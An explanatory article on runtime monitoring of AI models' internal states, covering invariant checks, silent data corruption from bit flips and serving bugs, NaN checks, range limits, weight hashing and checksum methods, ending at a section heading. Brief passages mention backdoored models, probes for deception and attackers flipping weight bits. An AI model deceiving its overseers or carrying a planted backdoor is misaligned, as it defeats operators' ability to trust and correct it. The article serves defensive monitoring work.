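# Runtime monitoring of internal states in AI systems with invariant checks

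## What is a model's internal state, and what does it mean to check it?

Runtime monitoring of internal states means checking the numbers inside an AI system while people are using it. Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which use long chains of multiplications and additions to turn an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output. Along the way they produce millions of intermediate numbers, called activations. Users never see these numbers, but the system's operator can record them. A runtime monitor is a program that checks them and raises an alarm when a check fails. It might catch a faulty chip, an image unlike anything in the training data, or a language model about to give harmful help. Whether it can do so reliably, and with little enough computation to run on every request, depends first on what the activations are and what anyone can truthfully say about them.

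### From input to output

A network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and two outputs, A and B, is small enough to work through by hand. Each hidden neuron multiplies the inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds the products and replaces a negative sum with zero. In this example, the three neurons have weights (1, −1), (−1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). For the input (3, 1), the sums are 2, −2.5 and 2.5, so the hidden neurons hold the values 2, 0 and 2.5, which are called the hidden layer's activations. Output A is twice the first activation plus the third, which is 6.5. Output B is minus the first activation plus three times the second plus twice the third, which is 3. The network's answer is A because A has the higher score.

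An engineer with access to the machine can see all of these values. The twelve weights are set during training and stay the same for every input, while the activations are computed anew each time. A monitor can store the activations in full or keep a simplified record called an activation pattern, which is "on, off, on" for this input. The raw scores, 6.5 and 3, are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1, here about 97% for A and 3% for B.

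A transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, does the same sort of arithmetic at much greater length. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, follow what happens next. The token's vector starts a running total called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it twice. If x is the residual stream on entry to a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

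x′ = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x′ + FeedForward(x′)

The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. For each token, it computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query by the key of each earlier token and by its own key, divides the results by a constant, and applies softmax. The resulting weights sum to 1 and determine how much of each token's value is added to the total. The feed-forward block works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each value in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for the values just after the nonlinear function. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts these into probabilities for the next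 token.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, explains that each block only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. The stream is a convenient place to attach a monitor, since one reading includes the output of all earlier layers.

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they do not change when new text arrives. Software that serves language models therefore stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. Most activations disappear within a fraction of a second, but a wrong number in the cache can affect every later token in the conversation.

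A model's internal state is everything it holds at a given moment: activations, stored context and weights. Even a modest model has a large internal state. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes Gaperon, a language model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer produces a new version of the stream, which gives 131,072 numbers per token and about 131 million for a text of 1,000 tokens, not counting neurons, keys or values.

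### How ordinary software checks itself

Programmers have long used assertions to check a program's internal state. An assertion is a line of code that tests an invariant, which is a property that should hold whenever the system works correctly. Suppose a program inserts a 7 into the sorted list 2, 5, 9, and an assertion then compares each number with the next. If a bug has put the 7 at the end, the comparison of 9 with 7 fails and the program stops there. Without the assertion, the program might go wrong only much later, when a search that relies on the order misses an entry. The assertion is easy to check because it doesn't need a copy of the right answer, but it misses bugs that leave the list in order. If a bug drops the 7, the assertion still passes because 2, 5, 9 is sorted.

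Runtime verification makes this habit systematic. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as a device that reads the record of a run so far and yields a verdict. It may work online, while the run continues, or offline, on recordings. Unlike model checking, an older technique that examines every run a mathematical model of the system allows, a runtime monitor examines only the run that actually happens. It can therefore handle systems that nobody can analyse in full, but it proves nothing about other runs.

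Leucker and Schallhart also require a verdict of "inconclusive". Take the rule that no bad event may occur before a program has initialised. The rule is permanently broken if a bad event occurs before initialisation, and permanently satisfied if the program initialises without one. Until either happens, the monitor should report "inconclusive". They also distinguish a fault, which is a wrong state inside the system, from a failure, which is wrong external behaviour. This distinction matters a good deal for neural networks because a monitor of internal states looks for faults, and a fault need not lead to a failure. Even some correct alarms will therefore concern runs whose output was fine.

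In runtime verification, the properties usually come from a written specification, and software generates the monitor from it. But specifications are tedious to write, and many programs have none. Daikon, a tool from MIT, infers properties from recorded runs instead. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes its generate-and-check algorithm. Daikon has 75 kinds of property, for instance that a variable is constant, stays within a range, never exceeds another variable, or is sorted. In its simplest form, the algorithm assumes that every property holds for the program's variables at the start and end of every procedure, runs the program, and discards any property that an observed value contradicts. For each remaining property, Daikon computes the probability that the pattern would appear by chance in random data, and it reports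 only those for which this probability is small. The results are "likely invariants", which held in every recorded run but may not hold in the next.

Their worked example is a stack, a data structure in which the last item in is the first out, with a fixed maximum size. Daikon reported that the index of the top item always lies between −1, for an empty stack, and the length of the array minus one. This is correct, and a programmer would have written the same. Daikon also reported that no item on the stack is ever null (an empty reference), but only because the test program had never pushed a null. Overall, the method does well on ordinary code. For Java programs, an automatic verifier could prove more than 95% of the properties that Daikon reported. An earlier study, *Dynamically discovering likely program invariants to support program evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001), recovered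 the invariants that a textbook author had built into example programs. Several other groups then compared invariants from training runs with later, real runs, and treated any violation as a sign of a bug. Most monitors of neural networks follow this template.

### Nobody wrote down what a hidden neuron should hold

The stack index has a name and a known purpose, so a programmer reading Daikon's output can tell a requirement from a pattern that just happened to hold in the tests. A hidden neuron has no name or known purpose. Barez and colleagues write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) makes a similar point: engineers know the exact arithmetic of each neuron but not why the whole network produces the behaviour they see. If a tool reports that neuron 1,207 never went above 3.4 in a million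 runs, no one can say whether 3.5 would be a malfunction or a response to a new kind of sentence. Daikon's method can still record patterns in a neural network, but people mostly can't judge which of them are requirements.

Engineers can specify the conditions in which a network should operate, but not the values its neurons should take. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Its operating conditions fit in a short table, with limits such as a roll of at most 10 degrees either way and a distance along the track between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles. (Only about 64% of the 12,212 training images met the conditions.) There is no such table for neuron values, and Dario and colleagues call assertions over them "opaque and uninformative" from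 the standpoint of system safety. A 2024 VORTEX keynote, *Runtime Invariant Checking in Robotic Systems and Deep Learning Models*, derives invariants for drones and ground vehicles from the laws of physics together with the vehicle's control algorithm. Its invariants for deep learning models come from the statistical distribution of activation values, because there are no equivalent physical laws for activations.

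The remaining option is to measure something that correlates with failure. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) argue that engineers generally cannot characterise violations precisely in such systems and have to develop surrogates for each requirement. The tool presented in *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) is probably the closest relative of Daikon. It records a network's activations for many inputs and learns rules of the form "if this neuron is on and that one is off, the output is label 1". Gopinath and colleagues call these rules "likely specifications". The qualifier "likely" is important because such a rule describes what the network does, including whatever it does badly.

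A better understanding of neurons might supply the missing specification, but single neurons often respond to several concepts that seem unrelated. Evidence from 2026 is more encouraging. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can describe a model's computation as sparsely with the neurons of feed-forward blocks as with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to break activations into more readable parts. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes an October estimate by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's range. One much-cited neuron fires for both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata thinks it picks out pointy objects, according to Hindustan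 Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The same article reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what any neuron does.

Even on Cammarata's view, knowing that a neuron responds to pointed shapes is not enough to determine what value it should have for a particular photograph, let alone whether the model's use of that value is acceptable. A description of how a model normally works helps someone write a requirement, but it is not itself a requirement.

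### Three kinds of trouble

Sometimes the arithmetic itself goes wrong. If a faulty chip stores 0 where the first hidden neuron in the small network above should hold 2, the score for A drops from 6.5 to 2.5 and the score for B rises from 3 to 5. The answer changes from A to B, and no error message appears. Engineers call this kind of wrong value silent data corruption.

The network can also do its arithmetic correctly on an input unlike its training data. If it receives (300, 100), the hidden neurons hold 200, 0 and 250, and the answer is A again, by 650 to 300. If every training input lay between 0 and 10, this wide margin is no evidence that A is correct. A difference between the data used to develop a system and the data it meets in use is called distribution shift. Here the activation pattern is still "on, off, on", so a monitor that records only on and off would miss the change, but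 one that records each neuron's range in training would flag it.

In the remaining case, the arithmetic is right and the input may be ordinary, but the model does something its operators do not want. For example, a language model can carry out every calculation correctly while explaining how to make a poison. The same is true of a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone planted and that a particular trigger in the input sets off. This case also includes ordinary mistakes. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, remark that even 99% accuracy means one wrong prediction in every hundred, and many of those errors occur on familiar-looking data. Dario and colleagues stress that a network may handle a strange input correctly and fail on a typical one, so unfamiliarity is only a rough proxy for error.

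Distinguishing these cases matters in practice because they call for different responses. Rerunning the computation on sound hardware fixes corrupted arithmetic, but if the problem is a strange input or an unwanted answer, rerunning will most likely reproduce it.

### Three kinds of check

Some properties are guaranteed by mathematics. Softmax outputs sum to 1 for any input and any learned weights. Checksum checks rely on a similar guarantee when they test whether sums over the inputs and outputs of a matrix multiplication agree. If such a property fails by more than rounding error, the computation has gone wrong, and we can tell this without knowing what the neurons mean. These checks detect only errors in the computation, so a model can pass all of them while writing a poison recipe.

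Engineers infer other properties from normal runs, as Daikon does. They record activations on ordinary inputs, note their ranges or patterns, and have the monitor flag departures. This method, called anomaly detection, needs no examples of the problems it is meant to catch. It can react to a hardware error, a strange image or a backdoor, but by itself it cannot distinguish these from one another or from something new but harmless.

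When engineers have examples of unwanted behaviour, they can use them to train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. A probe is often a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Researchers first used probes to study linguistic properties, such as whether a layer's activations reveal that a word is a noun. The same method can be used to look for signs of deception, so it can target unwanted behaviour directly. However, a probe is limited by the examples used to train it, and Barez and colleagues caution that it finds a correlation, which researchers still have to test by intervening on the model.

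Checks on a model's behaviour have weaker guarantees than checks on its arithmetic, because they depend on whatever data people happened to collect.

### Alarms and their errors

Most checks, other than those of exact properties, produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which the monitor raises an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm. The false negative rate is the share of bad cases that raise none, and recall is one minus this rate. If high scores indicate trouble, lowering the threshold catches more bad cases but also flags more harmless ones. Dario and colleagues call missed dangers "residual hazard" and wrongly rejected safe cases "availability cost".

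One of their monitors shows how a threshold can limit the false-alarm rate but leave the miss rate unknown. It measures four properties of each image, including brightness and saturation, and raises an alarm if any of them falls among the extreme values of the training set. If each of the four cut-offs excludes 1% of the training images, at most 4% of those images trigger an alarm, and roughly the same limit applies to new images of the same kind. The cut-offs don't determine what share of dangerous images the monitor misses, so measuring that share requires testing the monitor on dangerous images.

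Kaakai and Raffi report such a measurement for a system that inspects car welds at Renault, with a monitor that checks the input images for blur and bad lighting. An independent laboratory tested the monitor on 11,000 images. Recall was between 90% and 100%, depending on the image defect. For motion blur, however, precision (the share of alarms that are correct) was only 68%, and Kaakai and Raffi concluded that the number of false alarms was still too high. Precision depends on how common the problem is as well as on the monitor. For example, if 100 of a million requests are bad, a monitor that catches all 100 with a false positive rate of 1% also raises about 10,000 false alarms.

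## How does internal state get corrupted, and how far does an error spread?

Hardware faults, software faults and deliberate tampering can all put wrong numbers into a running model. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) distinguishes brief hardware faults from lasting defects. A particle of radiation can flip one stored bit from 0 to 1, or the reverse, without damaging the chip, though this is comparatively rare on the ground. A chip that is old or was made with a defect can keep producing wrong results, sometimes only when it is hot or heavily loaded.

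Server memory usually has error-correcting codes, extra bits that allow it to repair one flipped bit and detect two. The codes can miss three flips, and they don't help when the processor reads the right numbers but computes the wrong product. Companies that train large models therefore encounter silent data corruption regularly. It disrupted Google's training of its Gemini models every week or two. Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025). That is one interruption per 144,000 chip-days, or nearly 400 years of running a single chip, counting only the corruption Meta noticed.

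An attacker can also flip bits on purpose. In some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row of cells disturbs the neighbouring rows, and an attacker who shares the machine with a model may be able to use this to change its weights. A changed weight stays wrong until someone reloads the model. Most studies measure the average damage from random flips, which is a poor estimate of the damage from an attack because an attacker can choose which bit to flip.

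For people who use language models, faulty software is probably the bigger problem. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2026) collected 90 silent errors from the bug reports of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models. The most common symptom, in 43.8% of cases, was fluent text that scored worse on benchmarks. Half of the errors came from the model's own code or from the low-level routines that do its arithmetic. Another 30.6% came from the surrounding framework, and the rest were pure rounding problems.

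One of these bugs affected Google's Gemma 3. Five of every six layers in this model should attend only to a window of recent tokens, but a wrong setting in vLLM imposed the window on every layer. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by nearly 30%. When asked for the total of a food order that came to $29, the model answered $100. Developers took three months to find the cause. The chips had correctly done the arithmetic the software specified, so a checksum would not have caught the bug.

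Gu and colleagues' tool, Ekka, finds such bugs by running the same prompt through a trusted implementation and comparing activations. It divides the deviation in each component by the rounding error that the trusted version makes at low precision. The ratio stays near 1 for healthy components, but ranged from 3.1 to 1,093 for the faulty ones. On 17 real bugs, Ekka identified the faulty component in 80% of single attempts. The bugs were far easier to locate in the activations than in the text. Ekka is a diagnostic tool rather than a runtime monitor, because someone must already suspect a problem and have a second implementation available.

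### Three bugs in the servers behind Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how such faults affected a commercial service. In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. At first the complaints were hard to tell from the usual feedback, and Anthropic began investigating only in late August, when they had become frequent and persistent. Its evaluations had missed the problem, in part because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake.

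Claude generates text by drawing each token at random from a set of probable candidates, and one of the three bugs sometimes dropped the most probable token from that set. The software found the candidates with a fast approximate search, and a compiler bug made that search return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A December 2024 workaround for a related rounding problem had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround in August.

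An assertion could probably have caught this error, because the most probable token must be among the candidates. The check only has to find the largest value in a list the software has already computed. It would need a small tolerance, because two parts of a program that round differently can rank tokens with nearly equal probabilities differently.

The other bugs would have been harder to catch by monitoring internal state. A routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Those servers presumably did their arithmetic correctly, so catching the error required checking that each request matched its server, rather than checking activations. The remaining bug, a wrong setting on one group of servers, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong, such as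 Thai characters in an English answer. Such tokens don't violate any rule of arithmetic, but a statistical check might have flagged them. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

Users were also the first to notice a later fault in GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They reported garbled and repetitive output during complex coding tasks. Engineers could reproduce the fault only by simulating heavy load, according to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*. The main cause was that the server could reuse a block of KV cache memory before an earlier request had finished writing to it.

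Zhipu then built an alarm from data its servers already produced during speculative decoding, in which a fast predictor guesses several tokens ahead and the full model accepts or rejects the guesses. When the cache is corrupted, the full model accepts fewer of them. Zhipu now stops a response of more than 128 tokens if the accepted length falls below 1.4. It also stops one if the acceptance rate exceeds 96%, which tends to mean that the model is repeating itself.

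Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, quotes Anthropic's explanation of a 2026 bug in Claude Code, its programming tool. The tool was meant to clear old reasoning once from a session that had been idle for an hour, but it kept clearing it at every turn. No check on activations would have helped, because the model was correctly processing an incomplete text. Here too, Anthropic's evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems users reported, as techtrenches.dev's *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* points out.

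### What one flipped bit does

Hardware faults are easier to study than software faults because an experimenter can create them at will, one bit at a time. How much damage a flip does depends heavily on which bit it hits. A common 16-bit format, float16, has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits. If the exponent bits spell the number e and the mantissa bits spell m, the stored value is normally

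± (1 + m/1024) × 2^(e − 15)

The mantissa fixes the digits and the exponent fixes the scale. Engineers count the bits from the right, starting at 0, so bit 14 is the highest exponent bit. For the value 0.75, e is 14 and m is 512:

| Bit flipped | Stored bits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01110 1000000000 | 0.75 |
| Bit 0, lowest of the mantissa | 0 01110 1000000001 | 0.7505 |
| Bit 10, lowest of the exponent | 0 01111 1000000000 | 1.5 |
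| Bit 14, highest of the exponent | 0 11110 1000000000 | 49,152 |

In a 16-bit floating-point number (FP16), flipping bit 0 changes the value by less than a tenth of a percent. The effect of flipping bit 14 depends on the size of the value. Below 1, the flip multiplies the value by 65,536. From 1 up to 2, it produces infinity or "not a number" (NaN), a code for an undefined result that spreads through most later arithmetic. From 2 upwards, bit 14 is already 1, so flipping it divides the value by at least 65,536.

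Even a flip of bit 14 does not always change the answer. In the small network from the previous section, the hidden neurons held 2, 0 and 2.5. Flipping bit 14 in the first neuron turns 2 into 0, the same error that changed the answer from A to B in that section. In the second neuron, the flip turns 0 into 2, and B wins by 9 to 6.5. In the third, it turns 2.5 into 0.000015, but A still wins, by 4 to −2. A flip can also have no effect on the neuron's output. The second neuron's sum is −2.5 before the network replaces negative sums with zero. Flipping bit 14 of that sum gives −0.000015, which the network also replaces with zero.

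Altenbernd and colleagues saw a similar dependence on bit position when they trained a model with 60 million weights and flipped bits in the inputs to its matrix multiplications. They used bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits. Only flips in the top five exponent bits did measurable harm, and flips in the top three produced NaN values. Flips in the mantissa and the sign bit made no noticeable difference.

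### Single flips in three language models

Huang, Di and Li (2026) studied models in use much more broadly in *Not All Errors Are Equal*. Their tool, LLMFI, flips one bit per run at a chosen place and time. They tested models from Microsoft (Phi), DeepSeek and Google (Gemma), with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights, on thirteen tasks covering reasoning, languages other than English, mathematics and programming. A "computation fault" changes an activation just after the model has computed it, and a "memory fault" changes a weight. The models always chose the most probable token, so runs without a fault always gave the same output. They ran each input ten times per setting, with the fault at a random place, and the study took about 3,000 GPU hours.

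Huang and colleagues also varied the stage at which the fault occurred. During prefill, the model reads the prompt and fills the KV cache. It then produces the first token of its answer, followed by the remaining tokens one by one during decoding. The table shows percent accuracy on four of the tasks, averaged over the three models, with computation faults before the slash and memory faults after it.

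| Task | No fault | Prefill | First token | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 76.3 | 75.7 / 74.9 | 73.4 / 75.8 | 76.2 / 76.3 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 83.7 | 82.8 / 82.1 | 79.5 / 83.1 | 83.7 / 83.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 61.2 | 60.4 / 59.3 | 60.0 / 59.0 | 60.5 / 60.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42.4 | 40.2 / 38.2 | 38.5 / 37.4 | 42.0 / 41.9 |

The largest average loss on multiple-choice tasks was 4.25 percentage points, on BoolQ. On tasks with longer answers, it was 5.01 points, on HumanEval. All of these runs contained a flip. Even in the worst setting for BoolQ, the models' net loss was only about one correct answer in twenty.

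The first token matters so much partly because of how the tests work. In a multiple-choice task, the first token is the answer, so a later fault can't change the score. But the first-token stage was also the most sensitive on HumanEval, which asks for whole programs, most likely because early tokens set the direction for everything after them. Errors during prefill are dangerous because they can persist in the KV cache. In long answers, memory faults do more harm than computation faults because a wrong weight is used in every later step, while a wrong activation is used in a single pass and has no further effect if the token and the cache are both intact.

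Late errors can still reduce accuracy if they occur at certain steps. For one GSM8K problem, Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth step between steps 4 and 64. At most steps the answer stayed correct nearly every time, but at two of them accuracy dropped by up to 10%. They suspect that these two steps produce tokens the reasoning depends on, such as a number in the calculation.

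Flips in bit 14 cause most of the accuracy loss. When Huang and colleagues tested Phi on BoolQ, flipping this bit during prefill cut accuracy from 84% to 62.79%, while flipping any other bit left it at 80.46% or higher. If flips are spread evenly over the sixteen bits, the loss of about 21 points from bit 14 alone lowers average accuracy by 1.3 points. The overall loss they measured for computation faults during prefill was almost exactly the same, from 84.00% to 82.71%. This suggests that the other fifteen bits hardly matter here, although the single-bit figures are noisy (flips at one position gave 92.89%, well above the accuracy without faults). The study also found bfloat16 more fragile than float16, because its longer exponent allows a flip to change a value's scale far more.

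The effect of a fault also depends on where in the model it strikes. Accuracy held up when faults struck early or middle layers but fell somewhat when they struck the last three or four, where few computations remain to dampen an error. The most sensitive component was the down-projection, the second matrix of the feed-forward block, which shrinks a long vector back to the width of the residual stream. Faults in the last layer's down-projection reduced BoolQ accuracy from 82–85% to 72–77%. The matrices that expand the vector were the least sensitive.

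Huang and colleagues attribute this to dimension, because expansion spreads an error thinly over many values and reduction concentrates it. They may be right, but their comparison doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the down-projection's output goes straight into the residual stream, and in the last layer almost nothing comes after it.

### Training on defective machines

Real defects are more complicated than one random bit flip per run. Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption. Some had passed at first and begun to fail only after being used in training. Ma and colleagues paired each machine with a healthy one and trained identical models on both, using a compiler that fixes the order of every instruction. Two healthy machines would then produce results identical to the last bit, so any difference within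 a pair is due to corruption.

The error rate varied widely between machines. On the worst, 2.9% of the values from the attention blocks were wrong. On several others the share was below one in a hundred million, and three showed no errors in this set-up. Errors often came in bursts, and some values were off by a factor of more than 100. Even so, the gradient, the list of corrections that a training step makes to the weights, was never off by more than 5.1% of its size.

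Ma and colleagues then let the errors accumulate while they trained a model with about 8 billion weights from scratch for 2,500 steps. On all 15 machines the training loss, the usual measure of progress, looked the same as on the healthy machine, but the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy model's. The drift was similarly fast on most machines, regardless of how often each one made errors, so the errors seem mainly to have put training on a different path.

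Training can take a different path without producing a worse model. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral 7B, on question-answering tasks. Most of the resulting models were about as accurate as the healthy one, and their answers differed from its answers no more than those of a model trained on the same data in a different order. The exception came from a machine where the loss shot up near the end of training. The finished model scored 0% on a reading test where the healthy one scored 90.79%. On other machines, similar spikes came earlier and training recovered.

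In these experiments, comparing results after every block also slowed the chips down, and less heavily loaded chips made fewer errors. One machine produced wrong gradients at every step under lighter checking but made almost no errors when results were compared after every block. Anthropic's compiler bug also changed depending on whether debugging tools were on. A monitor that slows the system may therefore suppress some of the faults it is meant to detect, and engineers who turn it on only for occasional tests could wrongly conclude that a machine is sound.

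### Which errors a monitor needs to catch

In Leucker and Schallhart's terms, most of the errors in these experiments were faults without failures, so counting detected errors is a bad way to judge a check. Suppose 1,600 random flips hit a model, 100 in each bit position, and only those in bit 14 do harm. A check that detects only enormous values would prevent all of the harm by catching 6% of the errors, while a check that caught only the other 94% would prevent none of it.

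The most harmful hardware errors also tend to be the most conspicuous. A personal project, aaaab3n.moe's *KV Cache is More Robust Than You Think in Large Language Models*, offers some evidence of this for the KV cache. Replacing 2% of the cache with random noise made two small Qwen models collapse, but they tolerated zeros or content from unrelated text far better. aaaab3n.moe reports that the project began with an SGLang bug that scrambled the cache but still left accuracy at 75%. Software faults follow this pattern less reliably. The Gemma 3 bug reduced accuracy by nearly 30%, yet it may not have produced a single extreme value.

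Huang and colleagues propose a check in which the server computes the first token twice and starts again if the results differ. This lengthens the wait for that token by 3.37%. They rightly counted only the injected faults that lowered accuracy, and the check caught 82.2% of those. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the KV cache during prefill, so both computations read the same damaged cache and could produce the same wrong token.

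## Which properties must hold in every correct computation?

The simplest assertion about a language model is that none of its outputs is NaN ("not a number"). Because NaNs spread from layer to layer, a server can look for them in the logits alone. The serving program vLLM has a counter for this, corrupted_requests, which its *Production Metrics* defines as the number of requests with NaNs in their logits. vLLM's source code marks a request at its first NaN but counts it only when the request finishes, by which time the user may have read the whole answer. The check is off by default, and a comment in vLLM's settings recommends it for debugging low-level bugs or bad hardware but warns that it may add computation. A separate setting makes the server raise an exception when it finds a NaN.

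Passing a check for infinities and NaNs is weak evidence that a computation is correct, because most wrong values are finite numbers. For example, a bit flip that turns 0.75 into 49,152 passes. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected faults while training two small language models. The check added almost no overhead, but when each fault corrupted only ten values, the finished models were as bad as those trained without it.

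NaN can also disable other checks. Any comparison with NaN is false, so the rule "raise an alarm if the value exceeds 100" does nothing when the value is NaN. OSV's *CVE-2026-54235* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how a request could get past vLLM's input checks by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to NaN. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, reports the same error in the analysis of a fault detector, where it hid up to 14 percentage points of the detector's successes. The fix is to raise an alarm unless the value is at most 100.

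### Limits on activation ranges

Many harmful faults produce a valid number that is far too large, so engineers put limits on activations. The method in *FT-ClipAct* (2019) records the largest activation in each layer on a sample of ordinary inputs, uses these maxima as initial limits, and then tunes the limits layer by layer. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) adds limits at more points in the network, because an error that arises between two nonlinear functions can grow before it reaches the next limit. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes a version that sets a value to zero if it is above an upper limit or below a lower one.

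Setting a faulty value to zero often restores the right answer. In the small network from the first section, the hidden neurons held 2, 0 and 2.5, and the answer was A by 6.5 to 3. If a fault turns 2.5 into 40,000, B wins by 79,998 to 40,004. If a check then replaces any value above 10 with 0, A wins again, by 4 to −2, although both scores are still wrong.

These methods come mostly from image networks. Tight limits are harder to set for language models because some of their activations are very large in normal operation. *NLI* (2026) reports that at least 99.9% of the inputs to nonlinear operations in several language models fell between −150 and 150. Up to one value in a thousand could therefore fall outside that range, and at that rate a monitor on the 131,072 residual-stream values that Gaperon computes per token could raise 131 false alarms per token. The NLI software clamps such values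 to the range, with negligible effect on accuracy. So range limits seem to work better for silently correcting values than for raising alarms, at least in language models.

Like Daikon's likely invariants, a limit taken from sample runs is not guaranteed to hold, because a correct run on a new kind of input may exceed it.

### Hashes of the weights

Weights should not change while a model is in use, so an operator can check them exactly. SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same hash. The operator records the hash of a trusted copy of the weights, later computes the hash of the copy in use, and compares the two. A single flipped bit changes the hash, whether radiation or an attacker flipped it. The comparison needs no tolerance and almost never raises a false alarm.

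Hashing a model's weights requires reading every one of them. A model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes. Producing a token also requires reading all the weights once, so hashing them at every step would at least double the memory traffic. A server can instead hash the weights when it loads them and again at intervals, but a weight that changes between checks will affect answers until the next one.

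Activations have no trusted copy to compare with unless the computer calculates them twice. Xia and colleagues do this for the queries and keys in attention, then reduce each result to two short fingerprints and compare those, which avoids storing the full tensors. The simpler fingerprint divides the data into 64-bit words and records whether the number of ones in each bit position is odd or even. A single flipped bit changes this fingerprint, but two flips in the same position cancel out. The other fingerprint also depends on each value's place in the list, which makes such cancellation less likely. These fingerprints are good enough for detecting accidental errors, but they are not cryptographic hashes, so an attacker could probably find changes that leave them intact.

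### The checksum check

Most of a language model's work consists of matrix multiplications, and these obey an equation that a monitor can test without repeating them. If C = AB, the entry of C in row i and column j is the sum of A_ik × B_kj over all k. Adding up a column of C and changing the order of the additions gives

Σ_i C_ij = Σ_i Σ_k A_ik B_kj = Σ_k (Σ_i A_ik) B_kj

In words, the column sums of C equal the column sums of A multiplied by B. Take

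A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The columns of A add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying these sums by B gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72. The columns of C add up to 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72, so the check passes. If a fault changes 50 to 58, the second column adds up to 80 instead of 72, and the check fails.

The same argument works for rows. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these sums gives 41 and 93, which are the row sums of C. With the fault, the second row adds up to 101. The error must therefore be in the second row and second column, and subtracting the difference of 8 repairs it. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) locates an error from row sums alone by adding a weighted sum, which counts the first entry once, the second twice, and so on. The weighted sum of the second row should be 43 + 2 × 50 = 143, but with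 the fault it is 159. The weighted difference of 16 is twice the plain difference of 8, so the error is in the second column. This works only if the row contains a single error.

Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham introduced the method, known as algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT), in 1984. It is appealing because it needs little arithmetic. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the row check takes about 50 million operations, less than 0.1% as many.

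The choice between rows and columns matters when a model generates text for a single user. A then has only one row, so its column sums are the row itself, and the column check repeats the entire multiplication. The row check avoids this because B holds weights, which the server can sum in advance. If the server computes these sums when the model loads, the check can also detect a weight that changes later.

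Checksums can miss errors that cancel out. If one fault changes 19 to 27 and another changes 43 to 35, the first column still adds up to 62. The row sums would reveal this, but some sets of four errors can leave every row and column sum unchanged. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) presents SProbe, a method for faults that ordinary checksums miss in models that compute in whole numbers. One of the published schemes the paper compares with SProbe keeps only the remainder when each checksum is divided by 239, so it misses any error that adds up to a multiple of 239.

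### Why rounding forces a tolerance

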